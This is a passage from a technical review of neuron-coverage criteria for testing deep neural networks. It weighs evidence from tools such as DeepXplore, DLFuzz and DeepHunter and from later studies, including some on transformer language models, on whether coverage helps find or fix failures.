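By this standard, an average of 42% of the tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and the solver-based DeepConcolic were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. The invalid images also raised coverage. On LeNet-1, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore covered 36 of the 52 neurons, and the first 100 invalid ones brought the total to 42. Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's estimate of validity to what the search maximises, and report that this eliminated invalid tests.

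Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to judge whether generated inputs were valid, meaning that a person could confidently assign them a label from the task. They ran five tools on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs, always starting from images of the digit 5 or of a pizza. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for the ImageNet task. Two crowd workers, from a pool of 220, looked at each image and either chose a class or said that the image didn't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella changed DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network, so their results don't test its comparison between networks.

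The table shows their results for DeepXplore and DLFuzz, excluding images whose validity the two workers disagreed on. The last column combines the previous two.

| Task | Tool | Valid | Valid images that kept their label | Genuine errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 74% |
| Handwritten digits | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 60% |
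| House numbers | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Photographs | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Photographs | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |

DLFuzz's results on digits and photographs agree with Guo and colleagues' own check of its images. Its 50% on house numbers is harder to explain, because such small changes should rarely turn one digit into another. The house-number images are small and blurry, and some include neighbouring digits, so people may have read some of the originals differently from the dataset's labels.

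More realistic images aren't necessarily better tests, because they can lose their original label. The study included two tools that build images with generative networks. People judged nearly all of their handwritten digits valid, but only 54% of one tool's valid digits and 58% of the other's still showed the original 5. On house numbers, one of the tools kept the label in only 9% of valid images. CAGFuzz also makes its mutants with generative networks, so it may have the same problem, although Riccio and Tonella didn't test it.

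They also ran Dola and colleagues' automatic check on the same images, and it did very badly on DeepXplore's digits. Of the 93 images on which the two workers agreed, the check rejected 65, all of which the workers had accepted. It accepted the other 28, but the workers had rejected 18 of those. All MNIST digits have a black background, and DeepXplore often leaves a background that isn't completely black, so the autoencoder flags its images as unusual even though people can read them easily. On the ImageNet photographs, the check was instead too lenient and accepted everything, including images that people saw as meaningless patchworks.

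The 42% figure therefore probably overstates the problem, at least for digits. The check measures how closely an image resembles the training data, and testers often want images that don't resemble it. Across all five tools and three tasks, automatic checks agreed with people 78% of the time. People's answers suggest that between about half and nearly all of the misclassified images from DeepXplore and DLFuzz revealed genuine errors, depending on the task. These figures come from small samples of one digit and one kind of food.

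### Steering errors

The Udacity dataset records the human driver's steering angle in every frame, and that angle is still correct for a slightly darker copy of the frame. Pei and colleagues could therefore have measured how far each network's angle was from the driver's. Instead, they counted disagreements between the three networks, and those counts could include both small deviations and turns towards the guard rail.

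DeepTest, Tian and colleagues' follow-up to DeepXplore, blurs and shears road images and checks one driving network at a time against rules about how its behaviour may change. Dola and colleagues describe its search as greedy and driven by neuron coverage, meaning that at each point it takes the step that raises coverage most.

The rules need a tolerance because a steering network almost never returns exactly the same angle for two different images, so requiring equal angles would flag nearly every pair. Too large a tolerance would miss moderate errors. Changing an image can also change the correct steering angle, since shearing a road image may alter how sharply the road appears to bend.

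Neither tool shows how a wrong steering angle would affect a moving car. A driving network receives a new frame many times a second, so the car might recover from an error in a single frame. An error that lasted as long as the bad light would be far more dangerous.

### Malware that passes as harmless

The correct label is more certain in the malware cases than in most of the image cases. DeepXplore only adds entries to an Android app's manifest, so a malicious app stays malicious. In one example from Pei and colleagues, the added entries include a Bluetooth feature and a component called ".SmartAlertTerms", and the detector then marks the app as benign. In another, they include permission to make phone calls. For one malicious PDF, the three features that changed most were the file size (from 1 to 34 in the detector's units), the number of actions (from 0 to 21) and the number of end-of-object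 markers (from 1 to 20).

The search edits a list of features, and an attacker would still have to produce a file with those features. For an Android app, that can be as simple as adding a few lines to the manifest. A PDF is harder because its size and various counts depend on one another.

The counts of disagreements are less informative than the examples. Each of the 2,000 Android seeds led to a disagreement, but 123,453 of the 129,013 apps in the dataset are benign. If the seeds had the same mix, only about 86 were malware, and most of the disagreements were about benign apps.

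The Android detectors that DeepXplore tested were also weaker, and so easier targets, than their accuracies of 98.6%, 96.82% and 92.66% suggest. On data with that mix of benign and malicious apps, a program that always answered "benign" would be right 95.7% of the time, more often than the third detector, though a developer may accept lower accuracy to catch more malware.

### Forbidden words from a small text generator

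Odena and Goodfellow made up their own oracle for text. They trained a small network to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, and decided that it should not repeat a word too many times in a row or produce any of ten blacklisted words. They ran TensorFuzz and random search for 24 hours each. Both found prompts that made the network repeat words. TensorFuzz also got it to produce six of the blacklisted words, while random search got it to produce only one.

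Each method had a single run, so part of the gap could be luck. Whether these outputs are bugs is also debatable, because the network learned to imitate its training text and was not trained to avoid particular words. The results also depend on the fixed random seed. The same prompt might produce something harmless with a different seed, so a tester would have to run each prompt many times to estimate how likely a forbidden word is.

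### What researchers did with the failures

Misclassified inputs can be used as extra training data. Pei and colleagues labeled 100 of DeepXplore's inputs by the networks' majority vote, added them to the 60,000 training images of each digit network, and trained for five more epochs. They report that accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than it did with the same number of random images or adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues did the same with 114 of DLFuzz's images on three digit networks and report a gain of up to 1.8%. They did not compare this with the gain from adding other images or from simply training for longer.

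These gains are hard to reconcile with the networks' starting accuracies. Pei and colleagues list the three digit networks at 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96%, so a perfect score would add at most 1.67 points. A 3-point lead over other ways of retraining would be possible only if those made the networks worse. Guo and colleagues say they tested the same networks, and their 1.8% gain is also slightly above the limit. Both teams probably started from less accurate versions or measured accuracy on different images. Either way, the figures don't show that a well-trained network would gain that much.

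Xie and colleagues used generated images to compare networks rather than repair them. They saved each network at two earlier stages of training, fuzzed the final version, and tested the earlier versions on the images that the final version classified correctly. On images found with neuron boundary coverage, the earliest version averaged 86.4% accuracy and the middle one 91.5%, although both had classified every seed correctly. This ranks the versions in the right order, but the middle version would probably have scored higher anyway, because the test kept only images that the final version got right and the middle version had been through more of the same training.

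Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to look for corrupted training data. They trained one LeNet-5 on the normal MNIST images and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s (roughly 1,800 images) were labelled 1. DeepXplore generated inputs that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. Pei and colleagues then searched the training set for the images most similar to these inputs and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

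The paper doesn't report how many correctly labelled images the search also flagged. Without that number, 95.6% is hard to judge, because a search that flagged every image would catch all the bad labels. The method also depends on a second network trained on clean data. In this experiment, anyone with the clean dataset could have found every wrong label by comparing it with the corrupted copy. The method would be more useful to someone who has a trustworthy network but not its training data, and who already suspects which two classes an attacker has mixed up.

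## How much did coverage guidance help?

The failure counts so far don't show how much the coverage signal contributed, because each tool combined it with something that can find failures by itself, such as gradients, lighting changes or large amounts of random mutation. Measuring its contribution requires a comparison that changes only the coverage signal. Pei and colleagues ran one on DeepXplore.

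Each of three runs drew 2,000 digit images as seeds and compared searches with the weight on the coverage term, $\lambda_2$, set to 1 against searches with it set to 0, which switches the term off. The runs measured neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25.

| Run | Coverage, term off | Coverage, term on | Differences found, off | Differences found, on | "Diversity", off | "Diversity", on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
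| 1 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The coverage term raised coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and cut the number of differences by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because diversity rose by 7 to 30%.

However, diversity here means the distance between a generated image and its seed, measured as the sum of the absolute pixel changes. It doesn't compare the generated images with each other, so ten identical copies of a heavily brightened digit would score higher than ten lightly altered images that the network misclassifies in ten different ways. This experiment also used only the lighting rule, so the score mostly reflects how much the search brightened or darkened each image. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, the average change in the first run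 was about 0.30 per pixel without the term and 0.36 with it. The search could have produced that gain just by brightening or darkening each image slightly more.

With the term off, scores also ranged from 170.8 to 237.9 across runs, a wider gap than the term produced within any run. In the term's favour, all three runs changed in the same direction, and coverage rose even though the search saved fewer images.

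DeepHunter's comparison with random selection is even less informative about coverage, because the experiment varied only how the fuzzer picked inputs from its corpus. Under both selection rules, the fuzzer used coverage to decide which mutants to add to the corpus. It found only 3% more errors when it chose the least-used inputs than when it chose uniformly at random.

Later researchers tested more directly whether coverage could score a finished test set, steer a search towards failures, or choose which failures to train on. A measure could work for one of these purposes and fail for another, so the evidence for each needs separate treatment.

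### Does a higher score mean a better test set?

The early case for coverage as a score was that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding any images can raise coverage, because the test set gets bigger. They measured 58.53% k-multisection coverage for ResNet-20 on 5,000 ordinary colour photographs. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs raised it to 64.50%.

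They therefore ran a larger study in which all the test sets were the same size. It covered nine pairs of networks and datasets, including two steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each network and attack method, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. A correlation of 1 would mean that test sets with more adversarial inputs always had higher coverage, 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean they always had lower coverage.

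The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the attacks on each network. Surprise coverage here is the likelihood-based version.

| Network and data | Neuron coverage | Strong activation | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | −0.14 to 0.13 | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.25 to 0.03 | −0.18 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.36 to −0.25 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
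| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.09 to 0.34 | −0.25 to −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.34 | −0.05 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 to 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Dave, steering | −0.86 to 0.19 | −0.65 to 0.53 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Chauffeur, steering | −0.06 to 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | −0.79 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

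Neuron coverage did not help identify the test sets with more altered images, and it was often lower for those sets. The finer k-multisection measure did no better. Its correlation with the number of altered images was negative in 45% of cases. On the Chauffeur network the correlation was −0.99, so test sets with more altered images almost always had lower coverage.

Strong activation coverage did best among the measures that count neurons, but only 17% of its correlations were moderate or better, meaning at least 0.4. Some of its success came from one crude attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by a fixed amount in a single step. On ResNet-20 its correlation was 0.72 for FGSM and at most 0.14 for the other three attacks. Chen and colleagues explain that FGSM, unlike the other attacks, does not keep the change as small as possible. It is therefore more likely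 to produce unusual or even irrelevant images, which more easily push neurons beyond their training range.

Surprise coverage was more promising, with moderate to very strong correlations on five of the nine networks. It failed on the other four, which include both ImageNet classifiers and the CIFAR-100 classifier. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because the metric compares a new input with training examples of the predicted class, which is misleading when the network often predicts the wrong class. The CIFAR-100 network got only 71% of its ordinary test images right, and the two ImageNet networks 65% and 68%.

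The result also depended heavily on the upper bound, above which the measure ignores inputs as too surprising. When Chen and colleagues lowered the bound to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for FGSM on ResNet-20 fell from 0.71 to −0.86. They describe the change in the bound as slight, but the excluded inputs were probably mostly adversarial, so the new bound may have removed the very inputs that were supposed to raise the score.

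Chen and colleagues also built test sets from ordinary inputs only and measured the correlation between coverage and the share of inputs that the network got wrong. None of the 61 correlations was moderate or strong, and 74% were not statistically significant. They attribute this to networks making few mistakes on ordinary inputs. This explanation fits LeNet-5, which would get about 13 images wrong in a set of 1,000, but it is less convincing for the CIFAR-100 network, which would get nearly 290 wrong and whose correlations still lay between −0.17 and 0.04.

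The study counts errors but does not measure how varied they are. A test set with 300 versions of one failure would score higher than one with 50 unrelated failures, although a developer would learn more from the second. Coverage could still track the variety of errors instead of their number.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between coverage and the quality of the network itself. They trained 25 image classifiers from four families, then retrained each one separately on adversarial examples from three attacks, which gave 100 networks in total and took more than 6,100 GPU hours. Their two main measures of robustness were the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, and the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest input change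 that could alter the network's answer.

Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

This result is weaker evidence against coverage than it may seem. Dong and colleagues used the same standard test set for every network trained on a dataset, so the coverage scores differed only because the networks did. We wouldn't expect one ordinary program to have fewer bugs than another just because the same tests run more of its code. Coverage is supposed to help developers find faults that they then fix, so the retraining experiments are a better test of it.

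### Does pushing for coverage find more failures?

Harel-Canada and colleagues added a coverage goal to two established attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that alters the network's answer. With the extra goal, the second attack looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert + c \cdot L(x + \delta, y) + w \sum_{l} D(out_l(x + \delta),\ U)$$

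The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network's output moves away from the correct answer $y$. The constant $c$ balances the two. In the last term, $D$ measures how far the activations in layer $l$ are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which every neuron is equally active. $D$ is large when a few neurons account for most of the activation, so reducing it tends to activate the less active neurons. This term acts on a whole layer, whereas DeepXplore tries to activate one neuron at a time.

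Setting the weight $w$ to 0 gives the ordinary attack, so the comparison isolates the effect of the coverage goal. The table shows the average share of images on which the attack succeeded.

| Weight on the coverage goal | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, and trying to raise coverage uses some of that change. Adding an unrelated goal would presumably have made some attacks fail too. The figures therefore show that pursuing coverage makes such an attack succeed considerably less often, but they do not show that active neurons protect a network from errors.

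Harel-Canada and colleagues then checked whether test sets with higher coverage contained more failures. They generated 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks, including two steering networks, and measured coverage at four thresholds. They calculated 64 correlations, one for each combination of two attacks, eight networks and four thresholds. Two were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative.

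Most of these correlations were weak, however, and their averages at each threshold lay between −0.38 and 0.10. The strongest negative one, −0.83, came from a DenseNet classifier at a threshold of 0. Coverage of that network started at 96.46%, and the extra goal raised it by an average of only 0.04% of its starting value, so coverage varied too little for the correlation to mean much. Overall, the results suggest that neuron coverage has little to do with how many failures a test set contains, and that pushing for coverage reduces the number of failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making coverage the goal of a search, though they don't call it useless.

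The extra goal also made images less realistic, as measured by two automatic scores used for computer-generated images. Of 64 correlations between coverage and realism, one was strong and in the hoped-for direction, while 44 were in the wrong direction. This agrees with the finding that invalid images raised coverage on LeNet-1.

Coverage-guided fuzzers have to be tested separately because they don't add a coverage goal to a gradient attack. Yang and colleagues repeated and extended an earlier study that compared DeepHunter with PGD. In that study, each method altered 1,000 images for each of eight networks that classified digits, house numbers or small colour photographs. PGD fooled the networks on 88.7% to 100% of its images, and DeepHunter on 61.7% to 94.4%. DeepHunter did better on only one network, a VGG-16.

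PGD also made much smaller changes. On images of digits, its largest change to any pixel was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DeepHunter's was close to 1. That comparison is unfair to DeepHunter, since a slight rotation can turn a black pixel white without making the digit harder to read.

Yang and colleagues added satellite photographs, a larger network and FGSM, which needs much less computation than PGD. Gradient methods again caused significantly more misclassifications (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times). The researchers also suspected that rotation, blurring and similar changes, which gradient attacks can't make, might be making DeepHunter less effective. To check, they limited one version to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels, and another to rotation, blurring, scaling, shearing and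 shifting. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they fooled the networks (p = 0.45).

These comparisons show that gradients beat random mutation, which isn't surprising when a tester has access to the weights. They don't show what DeepHunter would find without its coverage signal. The earlier study tested coverage more directly by altering the gradient attacks to limit the increase in coverage, and the attacks still succeeded on almost every image. A search can therefore find plenty of failures without increasing coverage much.

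Measuring coverage also takes time away from the rest of the search. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, collecting neuron coverage for 1,000 ImageNet photographs took about seven minutes on VGG-19 and 22.6 minutes on ResNet-50. Distance-based surprise coverage took 53.5 minutes on ResNet-50.

### Does coverage choose better training data?

Even if coverage guidance doesn't find more failures, it might find the ones that are most useful for retraining. Pei and colleagues reported a gain from retraining on DeepXplore's images, but they did not compare these with images from a search without the coverage term, so we can't tell whether coverage contributed to the gain.

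For each of their retrained networks, Dong and colleagues calculated how much the adversarial examples had raised coverage of the original network and how much training on them had improved robustness. They found no significant positive correlation between the two for any coverage criterion. On CIFAR-10, top-k coverage correlated negatively with the change in the CLEVER score, and robustness improved most in networks that had kept more of their original accuracy.

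They suggest why the comparison with ordinary software fails. When a programmer fixes a bug, the rest of the program usually stays the same, but retraining can change all of a network's weights, so the retrained network may behave like a new one with new faults. They offer this as an explanation that still needs testing.

Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study that added ten batches of 250 altered images to the training data, choosing images that raised coverage, and retrained the network on the larger set after each batch. In both studies, coverage increased throughout, but none of the measures of robustness rose or fell steadily.

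They then ran a more useful comparison. At each stage they altered training images and split the ones the current network got wrong by whether they raised coverage. They retrained copies of the network on each group and compared the copies on eleven measures, such as how often attacks succeeded and how much an attack had to change an image. If the failures that raised coverage were better training data, the copies retrained on them should have done better.

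There was no significant difference on any of the eleven measures. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, all above the usual cut-off of 0.05. These results can't rule out a small benefit, especially as some p-values were fairly close to the cut-off. But a tester who has to calculate coverage for every image would want a benefit large enough to show up here.

Retraining also reduced accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that retrained networks did worse than the original networks on ordinary images (p = 0.002), whichever kind of method supplied the extra images. In the earlier study, retraining on DeepHunter's images reduced a VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.8% to 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

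Training also protected networks mainly against the kind of failure they were trained on. In the earlier study, training against PGD raised accuracy under that attack to between 9.6% and 50.6%, while most of the networks trained on DeepHunter's images stayed at or near zero. On DeepHunter's images, training against PGD changed accuracy by between −5.2 and 3.4 percentage points. Training on DeepHunter's images raised it by 1.1 to 6.9 points, except in the VGG-16 that had failed to train properly.

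PGD training never shows the network a rotated or blurred picture, but that explains at most part of why it doesn't fix the failures DeepHunter finds. Yang and colleagues used the version of DeepHunter that makes neither kind of change, and PGD and FGSM training still did not fix the failures it found.

Tools like DeepHunter are worth keeping in a test suite because they find failures that standard adversarial training leaves in place. This supports using random image changes, but not necessarily the coverage signal that selects among them, since failures that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than other failures.

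### Why failures turn up whatever the coverage

In an ordinary program, a bug sits at a particular place in the code, and a test can't trigger it without running that code. Covering more code is therefore necessary for finding more bugs, though it doesn't guarantee finding them. A neural network's faults may not sit in particular places. Dong and colleagues cite earlier research that found adversarial examples throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up. Chen and colleagues cite work that found adversarial inputs spread widely across the same regions as ordinary ones.

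Coverage helps a tester find failures concentrated in a region they would otherwise miss, but it adds nothing if failures are spread evenly. Suppose a criterion divides all possible inputs into ten equal regions, and 1% of inputs fail. If the failures are spread evenly, 1,000 tests find about ten of them, whether the tests cover all ten regions or only one. If every failure lies in a single region, 10% of the inputs in that region fail. In that case, 1,000 tests in one of the other regions find no failures, while 100 tests in each region find about ten.

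Adversarial examples seem to be spread fairly evenly. For instance, DeepXplore's searches on photographs ended in a disagreement for nearly every seed. When almost any starting image has a failure nearby, a search aimed at errors doesn't need to reach a new region, and a coverage goal can only draw it away from the nearest failure.

This explanation fits the attack results well, but it covers a particular kind of failure. The clown photograph that a network mistakes for a car is a rare combination of ordinary features, and such failures might be concentrated in regions that normal test sets seldom reach. Most of the experiments above altered existing images to cause errors, so they are weak evidence about this case. Chen and colleagues also used test sets of unaltered inputs, which are closer to this case, and coverage did badly on them. However, they drew those inputs at random from standard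 test sets, which may contain few such rare combinations.

### Do better criteria help?

Some supporters of coverage reply that the studies tested crude measures. Dong, Harel-Canada, Chen, Yang and their colleagues did not test newer criteria that measure neurons together, such as NLC and causality-aware coverage, so their results are not direct evidence against those criteria.

The new criteria still have to do more than separate test sets that the old ones treat as equal. Dong and colleagues found that neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and the surprise measures all tended to rise and fall together across their networks, while the measures based on leaving the training range formed a separate group. A criterion can therefore be defined very differently from neuron coverage and still rank test sets in much the same way.

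NLC may also reward images simply for being extreme. In the three-neuron example, the original two tests score 0.49. If the first test were a strange image that drove the first neuron to 9 instead of 0.9, the score would jump to 22.6. Unless a tester removed invalid images first, NLC could favour them, as boundary coverage seems to. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that extra tests can lower the NLC score, which is also a problem when comparing test sets of different sizes.

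### Is variety the better goal?

A stronger reply is that the critics should have measured the variety of errors rather than their number. Pei and colleagues claimed only that coverage would produce more varied errors, not that it would produce the most. On this view, a search that finds fewer failures is still successful if those failures have more causes.

The goal is sensible, but the evidence that neuron coverage helps achieve it is poor. DeepXplore's own experiment shows that pixel distance from the seed doesn't measure variety. Lee and colleagues counted the distinct wrong labels for each image, which is closer to what a tester wants, and by that measure DeepXplore's way of choosing neurons never beat random choice.

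Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how evenly a network's answers to a test set were spread across the classes, using Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology. It is 1 when all the answers are equally common, and would be about 0.22 if a network put 91 of 100 images into one class and one into each of the other nine. A test set that exposes many kinds of error should usually score higher than one that keeps pushing images into the same wrong class.

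Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and evenness, three were strong and positive, and 21 were negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes activate more neurons than others. A search for higher coverage therefore tends to push images towards those classes, which can make its wrong answers less varied.

Wrong labels are only a rough guide to the causes of failures. A network can mislabel two cats as dogs for unrelated reasons, and one faulty feature can lead to several wrong labels. A direct test would need to group failures by the fault behind them, perhaps by checking whether fixing one failure fixes the others. Without such a test, supporters can still argue that coverage finds something valuable that these measures miss, but they don't have good evidence.

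### Replacing coverage with the loss

RobOT, a later testing tool, chooses test cases for retraining using the loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) and the loss's gradient with respect to the input, instead of neuron coverage. This suits a developer who wants a network to resist small changes to its inputs. The loss is more directly tied to wrong answers than neuron coverage is, because a neuron can switch on without affecting the answer.

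The PGD results support selecting images by their loss. PGD also follows the loss, and it finds failures more reliably than DeepHunter. Training on its images makes networks much more resistant to the same attack, whereas coverage-guided retraining gave almost no such protection. Loss therefore has a known connection to this kind of robustness.

In the same results, protection against gradient attacks did not carry over to DeepHunter's images, and on the three house-number networks it lowered accuracy on them by about five points. A developer who measured a loss-guided tool only against gradient attacks would therefore learn little about how the network handles other changes. To prepare for rotated signs or a dirty lens, the developer would still have to generate images with those changes, whatever signal then selects the ones to train on.

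## Do coverage measures work on language models?

The evidence so far comes from image networks, apart from a few networks that read program code or recognise speech. Today's large language models are transformers, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Ren and colleagues tested whether the seven coverage criteria they kept after ruling out the most computationally demanding ones, including two versions of NLC, still work on transformers.

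### Turning a sentence into one number per neuron

A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a neuron produces one output per token. Coverage criteria use one output per neuron for each test, so Ren and colleagues average over the tokens, much as some tools average a channel over the positions in an image. Averaging can hide a strong response to a single word, just as it can hide a response to a small object in an image. This matters because one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

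Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, used the activations at the last token of the user's query instead, because those activations can depend on all the earlier tokens. They also measured coverage as the model generated its answer. In the larger models, the differences in coverage between kinds of query shrank with each new token. Ren and colleagues left the choice of tokens to future work.

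Activations also differ in scale between models. Zhou and colleagues set the neuron coverage threshold at 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 for their four models, so coverage percentages are not directly comparable between them.

Ren and colleagues used six models, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters (weights and biases) to a LLaMA model with 7 billion. Four tasks were classification by news topic, by sentiment, by whether two questions mean the same thing, and by whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation. Most of the detailed results cover three models: BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion).

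Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *RACC* that modern language models have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is roughly 30 or more times the size of that Llama-2. The largest model in Zhou and colleagues' study has 27 billion. Ren and colleagues found similar results from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, but they compared only three models, each with a different architecture, so we can't infer much from their results about far larger models.

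### Do errors add more coverage than harmless noise?

Because adding any inputs can raise coverage, Ren and colleagues compared two sets of altered texts. They started from 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made small spelling or word changes. One set had changes that left the answer the same (noise), and the other had similar changes that made the answer wrong (errors). In their example, a model judges whether two questions are equivalent. Changing "How" to "Htow" doesn't change its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" makes it wrongly call the questions equivalent.

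The table shows how much each set raised coverage when added to the original texts, averaged over the three types of transformer.

| Criterion | Rise from noise (percentage points) | Rise from errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Neuron boundary | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Strong neuron activation | 20.6 | 21.2 |
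| Causality-aware | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Errors raised coverage only slightly more than noise did. Ren and colleagues put the average difference at 0.32% in their abstract and 0.28% in the text, while the values in their table give about 0.23 percentage points. By any of these figures, most of the rise comes from adding new texts, whether or not the model gets them wrong. Of the 26 comparisons they could test, 16 were statistically significant, so the difference isn't pure chance, but it is too small to help a tester.

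In relative terms, causality-aware coverage separated errors from noise better than the other measures. On decoder-only models such as Llama-2, errors raised it by 0.6 points and noise by 0.1. However, the score was only about 2%, and the gap was much smaller on the other two types of model. NLC fell in all of Ren and colleagues' tests when they added errors. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness, which here gives a test set a lower score for containing failures.

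The 5,000 ordinary texts scored between 45% and 50% on boundary coverage for the three classification models, which is oddly high. Ordinary text should rarely push neurons outside their training range, so it should score close to zero, as the unaltered images did in DeepHunter's experiments. Presumably the ranges came from a small sample of the training text, so many of the supposed corner cases were normal behaviour. Zhou and colleagues left out all the range-based criteria because finding the true ranges would mean running the model on its entire training data. They stored activations for 8,000 queries, which amounted to 0.0002% of that data, and the activations took up 5.2 terabytes.

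### Can coverage recognise a varied test set?

Coverage did much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets made from a small share of them and many lightly edited copies. One set also had 5,000 texts, and the other was larger because it had more copies. A criterion passed if it scored the originals highest, the larger set of copies next and the smaller set lowest.

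A configuration is one criterion with one setting on one model. On the classification tasks, 26 of 33 configurations passed. Boundary coverage on Llama-2, for example, was 45.0% for the originals, 36.2% for the larger set of copies and 26.3% for the smaller. On translation and summarisation, 18 of 22 passed. Most failures came from NLC and its variant, or neuron coverage at low thresholds, where BERT's coverage was 100% on all three sets.

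Ren and colleagues next tested how coverage changes with the categories of the texts. They compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Boundary coverage on Llama-2 rose from 31.3% to 32.7% when the number of texts doubled, and to 45.0% when half of the 5,000 came from another class.

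The pass rates make these results look stronger than they are. Adding tests can't lower the score on most of the criteria, so the larger set of similar texts was almost certain to beat the smaller one. The comparison between sets of equal size is more informative, and most criteria passed it too, but those sets were easy to tell apart without measuring coverage. A tester could spot thousands of near copies by comparing the texts and check the balance of classes by counting the model's answers.

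Still, spotting repetition is useful when tests come from templates, which tend to produce many similar sentences. *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) measured how thoroughly tests exercise a transformer's attention layers. It used the measure to thin out test suites from CheckList, a tool that generates tests of language models' behaviour. This removed more than 60% of the tests on average and kept those that the models failed. The paper came four years before Ren and colleagues described their own study as the first on neuron coverage in transformers.

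### Does coverage guidance find more errors?

Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer for text. It started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The guided versions kept mutants that raised coverage and mutated them again. The table shows how many mutants changed the model's answer on the classification tasks.

| Guidance | Errors among 10,000 mutants | Time reported |
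|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Neuron boundary | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three together | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Combining the three criteria raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The abstract also gives 4.56%, but the 3.35% in the introduction matches none of the results. The guided fuzzer found 29% more errors, which is more than "slightly" in the abstract implies. Neuron coverage alone added 15 errors, which could easily be due to chance.

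On translation and summarisation, random mutation lowered the BLEU score by 7.11%. Guidance by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%.

The gain is surprising, because the same criteria could barely tell errors from noise. Ren and colleagues attribute it to a weak signal adding up over many rounds of mutation. A simpler explanation may be the repeated mutation itself. By their description, the unguided method mutated the original texts, while the guided fuzzer also mutated its earlier mutants. A text that has gone through three rounds of changes is more likely to confuse a model than one that has gone through a single round, whatever its coverage. Using three criteria together would also let more mutants back into the queue, since a rise in any of them was enough. A fuzzer that kept the same number of mutants at random would have separated the two explanations, but the study didn't include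 one. Ren and colleagues also don't report checking that the mutants kept their meaning after repeated changes, which matters because a model should change its answer if the meaning changes.

The benefit of coverage guidance also depends on how long it takes. Random mutation found an error in about one mutant out of six, so it would need roughly 2,870 more mutants to match the 456 extra errors. If producing and running those mutants takes less time than measuring coverage, the guidance saves no time. We can't tell whether guidance saves time without a time for the unguided fuzzer. On the generation tasks, the combined criteria took 7,702 seconds, more than two hours.

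### Why telling queries apart is a different achievement

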